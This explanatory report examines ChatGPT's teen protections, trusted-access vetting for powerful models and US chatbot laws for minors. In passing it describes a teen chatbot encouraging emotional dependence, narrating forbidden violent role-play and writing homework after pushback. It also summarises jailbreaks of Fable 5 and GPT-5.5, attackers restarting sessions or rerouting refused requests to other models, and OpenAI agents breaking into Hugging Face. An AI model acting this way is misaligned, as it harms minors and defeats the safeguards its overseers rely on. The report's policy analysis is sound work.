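The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts with a stated or predicted age under 18. The teen version is not a separate app or model. The rollout began on 18 August 2026, and OpenAI expected to finish it within two weeks, according to Constantin.

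The under-18 rules limit gore and sexual content, and prohibit romantic language and first-person violent role-play even without graphic detail. ChatGPT should not call itself a teenager's friend, suggest that it has feelings or encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI also added reminders to take a break and a warning about uploading sensitive images. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers can make the chatbot's tone warmer and more enthusiastic. That option is in tension with the rule about friendship.

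Much of the product is about homework. Study Mode guides a student through a problem with hints and questions, and a teenager who seems to want a finished assignment sees a reminder to try Study Mode.

Parents get controls and alerts only if they link their account to the teenager's. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time. A linked parent can set Quiet Hours, when the chatbot is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in Study Mode. OpenAI also alerts linked parents when it detects signs of suicide, self-harm or violence, and since 10 September it has done the same for signs of an eating disorder. Teenagers without a linked parent still get the content limits, but nobody gets an alert about these signs.

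### What the outside tests found

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's teen accounts in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts after the launch, from 25 August to 28 September. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half of them before the launch. The accounts had stated ages from 13 to 17.

The limits on content mostly held. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. It generally did not give instructions for self-harm or help with disordered eating, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. The limits on violence held less well. When ChatGPT was asked to play a father caught in a shooting at a carnival, it said it would keep the scene non-graphic and then narrated it, although the under-18 rules forbid the role-play itself.

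The institute's main complaint was that ChatGPT often failed to direct teenagers to help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The table shows what ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts contained on accounts with a stated age of 13.

| What the answer contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
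|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT therefore failed to give a resource for about one in four of the prompts that called for one, but it had failed almost as often before the launch. Results also varied widely by topic. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent on depression and rose from 4 to 58 per cent on substance use. On suicide and self-harm, 88 per cent of answers gave some resource in both rounds, below the 95 per cent that the institute requires.

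The institute applied a strict standard when it counted an answer that urged a 13-year-old to tell her mother immediately as a miss because it named no hotline or professional. That answer may be the best one for a teenager whose mother is helpful, but it is useless to a teenager who is afraid of a parent.

Before the launch, nearly every answer to the 201 prompts included a follow-up question, often about whether the teenager was in danger at that moment. Afterwards, 13 per cent did. A chatbot that asks fewer questions gives a lonely teenager less reason to keep talking, which fits the rules against dependence, but it also has less information about an emergency. ChatGPT still ended many answers with an offer to continue the chat.

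The teen version also still sounded like a friend. The institute tried 168 prompts about everyday teenage life on two accounts, one for a 13-year-old and one for a 17-year-old, and most answers closely matched the earlier ones. When a tester said that friends had complained about how much she talked to ChatGPT, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says the new version isn't "acting that differently" from the old one.

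The homework limits were the easiest to get past. When Study Mode was off, ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments, usually after showing the reminder. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that on launch day, a teen account used by a Business Insider reporter refused to write an essay on *The Crucible* but produced one after the reporter pushed back slightly.

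### The dispute over parental alerts

The tests of parental alerts produced the worst result and the sharpest disagreement. Testers played teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new linked accounts for between five minutes and an hour, and none of the accounts produced an alert. In tests that ran for weeks, the institute received four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on the topic but did not give the time of the conversation.

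OpenAI replied that most of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI now specifies and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts were past the waiting period and still produced no alert.

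OpenAI's objection weakens the result but doesn't refute it. The institute did not publish how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours, so only a handful of its "more than a dozen" failures may have come after that point. The institute's theory that alerts depend on weeks of worrying chats is also unproven, because the accounts that produced alerts differed from the new ones in several ways, including how long they had been linked. Few families will face a crisis in the first three hours, but a parent who links the accounts because something already seems wrong might. OpenAI added the waiting time to its help page only after seeing a draft of the institute's findings.

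OpenAI also told Fried that its own larger data showed hotline information appearing more often for users under 18 during the period of the tests. That could be true even if the institute's figures are right, since real teenagers ask different things from testers. OpenAI's claim would be easier to judge if the company published the data by topic. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. However, a rating this harsh does not suggest that the money bought leniency.

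### Is the teen version safer than the adult one?

The institute compared teen accounts from before and after the August launch. The earlier accounts already had some protections, and the institute did not test adult accounts with the same crisis prompts. Its results support the claim that the launch changed little, but they don't show that a 14-year-old would be just as safe in the adult version.

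A change of model also complicates the comparison over time. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, shows that the company replaced ChatGPT's default model on 6 August, more than three weeks into the institute's first five-week round. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, against 0.967 for the model it replaced. The new model, rather than the teen version, may therefore explain part of the fall in hotline referrals, and the institute acknowledges that it can't separate the two effects.

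### OpenAI's own under-18 scores

The same system card introduced OpenAI's first tests of its teen rules. OpenAI takes some of the hardest cases from real use, adds attempts to trick the model, and calculates the share of answers that follow the rules. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two August models, scored 0.984 on sexual content, 0.977 on self-harm and 0.927 on emotional reliance, but only 0.810 on eating disorders, which means that nearly one in five answers to these hard prompts broke the rules.

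A model can get a perfect under-18 score from OpenAI by never saying anything harmful, even if it never mentions a hotline. Unlike the institute's results, these scores therefore do not address the missed referrals. Both OpenAI and the institute find that ChatGPT usually avoids giving teenagers harmful sexual or self-harm content, so they agree more than their public statements suggest.

On 7 October, the day the institute published its report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Luna scored 0.904 on sexual content, down from GPT-5.6 Luna's 0.984. That is 96 failures per 1,000 hard prompts, up from 16. Scores for emotional reliance also fell.

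OpenAI gave three explanations: the test cases are deliberately hard, the measure is oversensitive, and a further classifier, not counted in the results, protects users in practice. Because the cases are hard, 0.904 shouldn't be read as a failure rate for ordinary chats, but their difficulty doesn't explain a fall from one model to the next on the same cases. An oversensitive measure could explain the fall if the new model's style sets off more false alarms, which human reviewers could check. The extra classifier is the most reassuring explanation, since teenagers use the whole product and not the model alone. OpenAI would support this point better by publishing scores with the classifier switched on.

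Chance may also have contributed to the October fall. In August, OpenAI said it had found no statistically significant differences from the earlier models, even though the eating disorder score had risen by about 17 points. If that is right, the test sets must be small enough for chance to change a score by that much.

Results also vary between models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra applies under-18 limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, reports further under-18 tests. A teenager's protection can therefore change when OpenAI replaces the model, even though the settings screen looks the same.

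### Teen versions from other companies

Other companies' teen versions have not done clearly better. The Youth AI Safety Institute lists both Google's Gemini with teen protections and the Gemini version for children under 13 as "High Risk", and Meta AI as "Unacceptable Risk". Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where they existed. It found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but could not safely handle the full range of mental health conditions.

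These ratings are a poor basis for ranking the products. They come from different dates and test plans, and the institute warns against comparing even its own 2025 and 2026 ratings of ChatGPT. A product also gets an "unacceptable" child-safety rating if it misses the 95 per cent threshold on a single severe harm, however well it does elsewhere.

Character.AI no longer has a teen version of open-ended chat to test. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) judged Character.AI and the companion apps Nomi and Replika unacceptably risky for anyone under 18, and seven months later Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors.

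### Minors who never enter the teen version

Some minors never get into the teen version, because they claim to be adults and age prediction misses them. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested this with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, during and after school hours. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in some answers, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version.

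OpenAI told Fried that an age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals. It said users get some added protection in the meantime, though less than in the teen version. A seven-day test is therefore too short to show that OpenAI would never have moved the accounts to the teen version. But the test does show that a 13-year-old who gives a false birth date on a new account can spend at least a week outside the teen version, and a crisis could happen in that time.

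ChatGPT could apply the teen limits to a conversation as soon as the user claims to be 13, and a user who is actually an adult would lose very little. Because remarks about age are easy to misread, OpenAI could wait for more evidence before reclassifying the account.

### What people did when other sites checked ages

Teenagers who enter the teen version can leave it by opening an account as an adult, borrowing someone else's or switching to another service. The best measurements of such behaviour concern pornography. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to compare American states that passed age-check laws with a weighted mix of states that had not. Three months after the laws passed, searches for Pornhub, the largest site to comply, were 51 per cent lower. Searches for the largest site that did not comply were 48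 per cent higher, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) were 24 per cent higher.

People in Britain reacted similarly. Daily use of VPN apps more than doubled after age checks for pornography became compulsory in July 2025, then fell part of the way back by November, according to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

Neither measurement separates minors from adults, who probably find it easier to pay for a VPN. The laws were meant to keep minors out, but these figures can't show how many minors the checks stopped.

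Since December 2025, Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. In January 2026 its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that platforms could find many young users once the law required it. But the figure counts accounts rather than children, and one child may have had several, including some they no longer used. It also leaves out children the platforms missed, those who came back with a false age, and those who moved to services the rule doesn't cover.

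### Do strict limits push minors to companion apps?

Nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for chatbots. Character.AI's ban was a good opportunity, because a large group of teenagers lost the same feature within a few weeks in late 2025, and researchers could have asked them where they went. Some may have turned to another companion app, some to ChatGPT and some to their friends, and each of these outcomes would support a different policy.

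The pornography evidence applies only partly to chatbots. A user who can't open one pornography site can easily find much the same material on another. A teenager who mostly wants help with essays has little reason to leave ChatGPT for Teens, but one who wants a romantic partner can't get that there and can on a companion app. Those who leave are therefore likely to include many of the teenagers who most need the protection of the limits on emotional dependence.

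How much it matters if teenagers leave the teen version depends on how much safer that version is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 teenagers would come to harm in the adult version, and that the teen version cuts the risk by a fifth. If all 1,000 stay in the teen version, 80 come to harm. If 50 move to an app three times as dangerous as the adult version, the total is 91, still below 100. If 100 move, the total is 102, and the teen version has done more harm than good. But if the teen version halved the risk, the total would be only 75 even with 100 teenagers leaving.

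The worry about companion apps therefore counts most against strict limits that do little to make minors safer, and against outright bans, which give every minor a reason to go elsewhere. It also applies to the institute's recommendation that OpenAI keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the protections work. In the institute's 2026 survey, 40 per cent of American 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned using ChatGPT. If OpenAI did this, many of them would presumably try another chatbot, and the institute rates the best-known alternatives poorly. A pause would make more sense if regulators required it of every company.

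OpenAI could use its own records to help show whether teenagers stay in the teen version. It could publish how many accounts it has moved there and how many of those were still active a month later. If the number fell only slightly, that would be good evidence that most teenagers stay. A sharp fall would not show where they had gone.

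## Whether vetting picks out users who are safe to trust

Trusted access makes sense only if the people a company approves are much less likely to cause harm than everyone else who wants the same help. In the invented example, where one applicant in 1,000 was malicious, vetting that kept out 90 per cent of the malicious applicants left about one malicious member in 9,000. If it kept out only half of them, about one member in 1,800 would be malicious.

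### What a check can establish

A passport and a matching selfie establish a person's name. A company register shows that a firm exists and how old it is. An employer can confirm a job, and a bank can confirm that it hired someone to attack its login page. None of these checks shows what the person will do with the model, whether they can keep it under control, or whether somebody else can get into the account.

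Identity records affect users' intent mainly by deterring misuse. A consultant whose name and employer are on file could lose their career over a single misuse, but an intelligence officer with a false name and a government's protection risks much less and can probably supply more convincing documents.

A track record is stronger evidence than a name, but criminals can have one too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The attacker had broken into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them for reporting flaws. Recent public credit for finding a flaw is one credential that can qualify a testing firm for Anthropic's Red Team Access. Two bounties would not make a lone criminal an established firm, but a person can evidently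 report flaws while also extorting companies.

Competence is just as hard to certify, because even an honest expert may be unable to control what an AI agent does. No vetting programme would reject OpenAI for lack of expertise, but according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, the company was still investigating in August 2026 how its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

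### Biologists whose intent Anthropic could not judge

Anthropic's report also describes five cases in biology. The researchers worked in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service and reached Claude through American servers or resellers, so they had not passed any vetting. Their cases are still a useful test of whether vetting picks out safe users, because they were working scientists and a check of name and employer would have confirmed that.

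In May 2026 a safeguard classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

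Volz interviewed Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, for the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Klein said the company could not tell whether anyone planned to turn the virus into a weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts because the consequences of missing a real weapons programme could be severe. It withheld the names of the scientists and their institutions, and said it was not claiming that they intended harm.

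The other cases were no clearer. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. This knowledge could help scientists spot a natural pandemic strain early or help someone create one. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. That request looks suspicious, though scientists also hide details from competitors.

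Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, a stronger claim than Anthropic's evidence supports. Weber wants companies to limit such powerful models to trusted researchers. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion, reasoning that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work.

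Vetting can't reliably identify intent, as Anthropic's own example of Biopreparat shows. This secret Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An interviewer would have found many of them qualified and sincere, and only someone who understood the institution could have seen the danger.

The military institute was also part of what alarmed Anthropic about the chikungunya project. Vetting therefore gives the company a reason for trust or suspicion that a classifier can't, but the company still has to guess whether a user is safe. In biology, checking the employer seems more useful than checking the person. Anthropic also wants to require data retention for this work, as it already does in its security programme.

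### Stolen and resold access

Approving a user doesn't ensure that only that person will use the account later. The ShinyHunters attackers stole API keys during several break-ins. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password, and anyone who copies it can use the account. The attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain.

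Other people buy access through resellers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers combine automated hacking tools, originally meant for authorised testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

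Anthropic reports that resellers create accounts in bulk with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys. It counted 5,380 fraudulent accounts in a single network. Banning these accounts often works only briefly. The scientists behind the chikungunya application normally used a platform that bought some of its access from resellers. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit the project's research documents.

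These cases concern ordinary accounts, which are easy to open. A reseller would find it harder to get thousands of vetted accounts, but each would be worth more because it comes with fewer refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore tightened their login rules. OpenAI requires individual members to use a hardware security key. Members of Anthropic's Defense Access tier have until 15 December 2026 to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

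Under that rule, the thief who used one key for three weeks could have used it for a week at most, unless they were still inside the victim's systems and could steal the replacement. But neither expiring keys nor hardware keys stop an approved member from selling time on the account. The company can catch such a member only by noticing unusual use, which is another reason to be wary of giving vetted customers zero data retention.

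### Attackers who don't need approval

An attacker has no reason to apply for trusted access if the public model will help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that its experts could jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning they could get around its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that probably no company can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

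Attackers can also avoid vetting by using open-weight models. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike, whom Johnson quotes, said that the safeguards on older models such as DeepSeek's are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who gets a refusal can start a new session. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the AI a target and very basic instructions. Within 90 minutes, the AI had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database commands.

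The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new, and that the tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise lack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers gained speed, persistence and low cost. Vetting can do little about attacks like these, because a cheap model is good enough to exploit a flaw that somebody should have fixed years ago. Vetting matters more for tasks that only the strongest models do well, such as finding previously unknown flaws.

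The evidence from biology is mixed. The platform behind the chikungunya application automatically sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them, so one company's strictness may only have moved the work elsewhere. But the bird flu researcher stayed on Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones, and Anthropic estimates that the weakest models gave limited, mostly clerical help. Restricting a strong model can reduce the help that a determined person gets, even if it doesn't stop them.

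### The order to cut off foreign nationals

In June 2026 the US government restricted access by nationality to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order was issued under export controls, the rules that limit which technology foreigners may obtain. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The ban also covered citizens of allied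 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A user's location would not have shown their nationality, since Americans travel abroad and many foreigners live in the United States. When a business connects its software to Claude, Anthropic may not know which employee sent a request. Dean Ball, a former White House official, said on X that users should expect to have to prove their citizenship, LBC reported.

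The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but its account is specific enough for others to check.

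On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the order's controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

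The government had tried to sort users by nationality, but Anthropic instead tightened the limit for all users, which suited the problem better. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak without breaching the order, while a German hospital's security team lost access. Nationality matters more when a foreign government might force its citizens or companies to hand over what they learn, but that concern hardly justifies treating a Canadian employee in San Francisco the same as a Russian spy.

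Better identity records would not necessarily have made the outcome fairer. If Anthropic had kept passport records for every user, it could have cut off only foreigners and continued serving Americans. Fewer Americans would have had reason to complain, so the foreigners might have waited longer to regain access.

### The cost to people left out

Independent researchers can't get the higher security tiers, however skilled or honest they are. Small firms can apply, but background checks, secure devices and proof of recent work cost a three-person firm proportionately more than a bank. Their clients also lose, because a small clinic may depend for its defence on a local consultant with weaker tools than those of the vetted testers a large hospital can afford.

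Recognised credentials don't always help in biology. Anthropic offers academic labs a plan that only a principal investigator (the head of a lab) or an equivalent can open. When Anthropic was enrolling the first members of its life-sciences access programme, it still limited biologists and chemists on that plan to its Opus models. A verified professor could therefore get the same refusals as an anonymous user. A young scientist needed the professor's support to join the plan at all.

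People in excluded countries cannot qualify. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If that is typical, a ban on whole countries mainly affects scientists whose work poses no special danger. Weber argues that the United States must deny its strongest models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea because those countries continue to develop biological weapons. This is a good reason to withhold help with dangerous viruses, since one mistake could be catastrophic, but not to refuse a chemist help with a battery.

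Companies in friendly countries also learned from the June order how quickly they could lose access. Just as Anthropic withdrew the models, BT became the first British company to announce that it had joined Project Glasswing, according to ICAEW, a British accountancy body. ICAEW says many countries are now considering how to build their own AI capabilities.

Turning away honest users is harder to justify in cybersecurity than in biology. Attackers already have models good enough for many break-ins, so refusing an honest defender often protects nobody. A broad lower tier of access, with quick decisions and a proper appeal, would reduce the harm to honest defenders. For work on pandemic viruses, the harm from approving the wrong person is so great that turning away some honest scientists is easier to defend, especially if they can do the work through an approved institution.

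### What data would settle the matter

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people and organisations applied to each programme, how many it approved or refused and why, or how many members it later removed for misuse or because someone had taken over their account. OpenAI's figures on how often its models comply with advanced security requests show what help approved users can get, but not how those users behave.

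The closest thing to such data is a statement in Anthropic's September report. None of its misuse cases between December 2025 and August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos models, except one case of illicit distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers without permission. Anthropic also saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. This is mildly encouraging, but few organisations had access to Mythos at the time, the period ended before Anthropic expanded its security programme in October, and the company can report only the misuse it detects.

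A clean record in a small programme is weak evidence that its members are safe to trust. If 1,000 independent members showed no misuse, and monitoring would have caught every case, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 9,000, a company would need about 27,000 members with no misuse.

Other tests could produce results sooner. An outside body could send in undercover applicants with false papers, borrowed identities or invented employers and count how many get through, much as testers in the Australian trial tried to get past age checks. It could also investigate a random sample of rejected applicants to estimate how many honest researchers the programmes turn away, which the companies may not know.

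## What American law requires of chatbots, and what the First Amendment allows

Companies mostly decide for themselves how to vet a virologist or a security tester. They have less freedom with minors, because American states have begun to set rules. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026.

The main laws differ in what a company must do when it doesn't know a user's age. Under California's first chatbot law, SB 243, a company has no extra duties to minors until it knows they are minors. Another California law, AB 1043, requires phones and computers to provide that knowledge. New York's S9051 requires companies to treat every user as a possible minor until an age check indicates otherwise.

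### California's duties towards known minors

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots and defines them by what they can do rather than how companies sell them. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), a companion chatbot gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. That may well include ChatGPT, although the law exempts bots used only for tasks such as customer service. Technology companies have been trying to get key products exempted from state rules, according to McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026).

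For all users, the company must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that the chatbot isn't human. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

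These duties barely limit what a chatbot may write. SB 243, for example, does not stop a chatbot from writing an explicit love scene for a user the company knows is 15. A company can also avoid the duties towards minors by not finding out which users are minors.

AB 1043 makes that much harder from 1 January 2027, when apps will have to request an age signal from the device or app store. Under the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), a developer that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. This also applies on the developer's website, so OpenAI would still count as knowing the age range of a teenager who has the ChatGPT app but logs in through a browser.

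A developer must follow the signal unless it has "clear and convincing" information of its own that the age is wrong. OpenAI may therefore have to decide whether its age prediction is good enough to overrule a phone's signal that the user is an adult. The state can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, but companies that make a good-faith effort are not liable for a wrong signal.

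AB 1043 sets no content limits and requires no documents. Meta, Google, Snap and OpenAI supported it, according to Smalley's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*. But EFF (2026) considers the law unconstitutional and expects the threat of fines to push operating systems and app stores into verifying ages. The law's good-faith protection should reduce that pressure, since a company that passes on a false age faces little risk of a fine if it followed the rules. EFF welcomed the legislature's decision in 2026 to drop a plan to extend the scheme to browsers and websites.

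### Adam's Law

In September 2026 California went further with SB 1119, or Adam's Law, presumably named after Adam Raine. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that offers a companion chatbot must either determine users' ages, starting with the device signal, or give everyone the protections for children. A company can therefore avoid age checks by adopting the single protective standard that some critics of sorting users by age favour.

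From 1 July 2027, companies that admit minors must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from expressing romantic interest in these users, claiming to have emotions, encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support or praising them out of proportion to the context. By default, the chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation into the next, with some leeway for users aged 16 and 17. Minors may chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults, so they remain in place for a teenager without a linked parent.

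Companies that exclude minors avoid most of these duties, though they must publicly describe how they check ages. For a company with few teenage customers, excluding them may be the cheapest way to comply.

SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's duties towards known minors. The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Orrick, but the replacement duties start six months later. For the first half of 2027, neither law will require the break reminders or the measures against sexual images. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

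Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of SB 1119 and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue, or their parents can sue for them. Large companies must also pay for an independent child safety audit by 2029.

### New York's twelve barred features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table groups the features listed in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

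| Subject | What the chatbot may not do |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine |
| Relationships | Imply a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user; give personal opinions or make emotional appeals; flatter; raise the user's emotions beyond what a direct answer requires; simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general may specify |
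| Memory | Use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session |
| Harm | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; put engagement ahead of its safeguards; produce sexually explicit content |

The law applies to almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers, whether or not people use it for companionship. It exempts systems for a business's internal use, and bots for customer service, research or technical help if they can't answer on other topics. A homework tutor that can also chat about a pupil's weekend is therefore covered. The Business Council of New York State complained that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions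 in NY Bill*.

That overstates the effect, because a minor may still use a chatbot without the barred features. But some of the features are hard to define. According to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), an earlier draft barred flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety, but legislators removed that condition. A tutoring chatbot that tells a pupil "that's a smart question" might now break the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said the broad wording leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

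### How a law about minors leads to checks on adults

S9051 protects "covered minors", defined as users whom the company actually knows to be under 18. A company may provide a barred feature only if the user is not a covered minor and the company has used an accepted method to establish this. It therefore cannot provide the feature to an adult it has not checked, even though the definition alone would allow it to.

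Suppose a 50-year-old New Yorker with diabetes wants a chatbot to remember what he said about his diet the day before. That kind of memory is one of the twelve barred features, so the company must either remove it for everyone in New York or check that he is an adult. The same applies if he wants the chatbot's opinion of his short story. Removing all twelve features would annoy adult users of most general chatbots, so most large companies will probably check ages.

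The attorney general can write detailed rules on the checks. Until those rules take effect, a company may use any reasonable method that guards against circumvention and keeps little data. It can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

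This interim standard doesn't rule out age prediction, so many adults might pass without doing anything. A company also appears to be safe if an accepted check mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, because it doesn't know the user is a minor. It runs a greater legal risk by flattering a 50-year-old it never checked than by flattering a teenager who got past a reasonable check.

Only the state attorney general can enforce S9051. A court can impose civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, award damages, and order the company to give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on that data. The law doesn't define how to count violations. If a court counted each unchecked user as one violation, 1,000 such users could cost a company up to $25 million in penalties.

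Most other states' companion chatbot laws protect minors only if the company "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. The table lists two more state laws and the bills that AVPA (2026), the trade association for age-check companies, was tracking in February 2026. Some of those bills may have changed or passed since then.

| State | Measure | Status | Age check |
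|---|---|---|---|
| New York | S-3008C: notice that the user is talking to AI, and a self-harm protocol | In force since 5 November 2025 | None |
| California | SB 867: no companion chatbots in toys for under-16s | In force from 1 January 2027 until 2031 | None |
| Florida, Missouri | Chatbot bills | Proposed in February 2026 | Required, with parental consent |
| Maine, Minnesota | Chatbot bills | Proposed in February 2026 | Required, without parental consent |
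| Oregon, Virginia, Washington | Chatbot bills | Proposed in February 2026 | Partial |
| Arizona, Hawaii, Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin | Chatbot bills | Proposed in February 2026 | None |

### The GUARD Act in Congress

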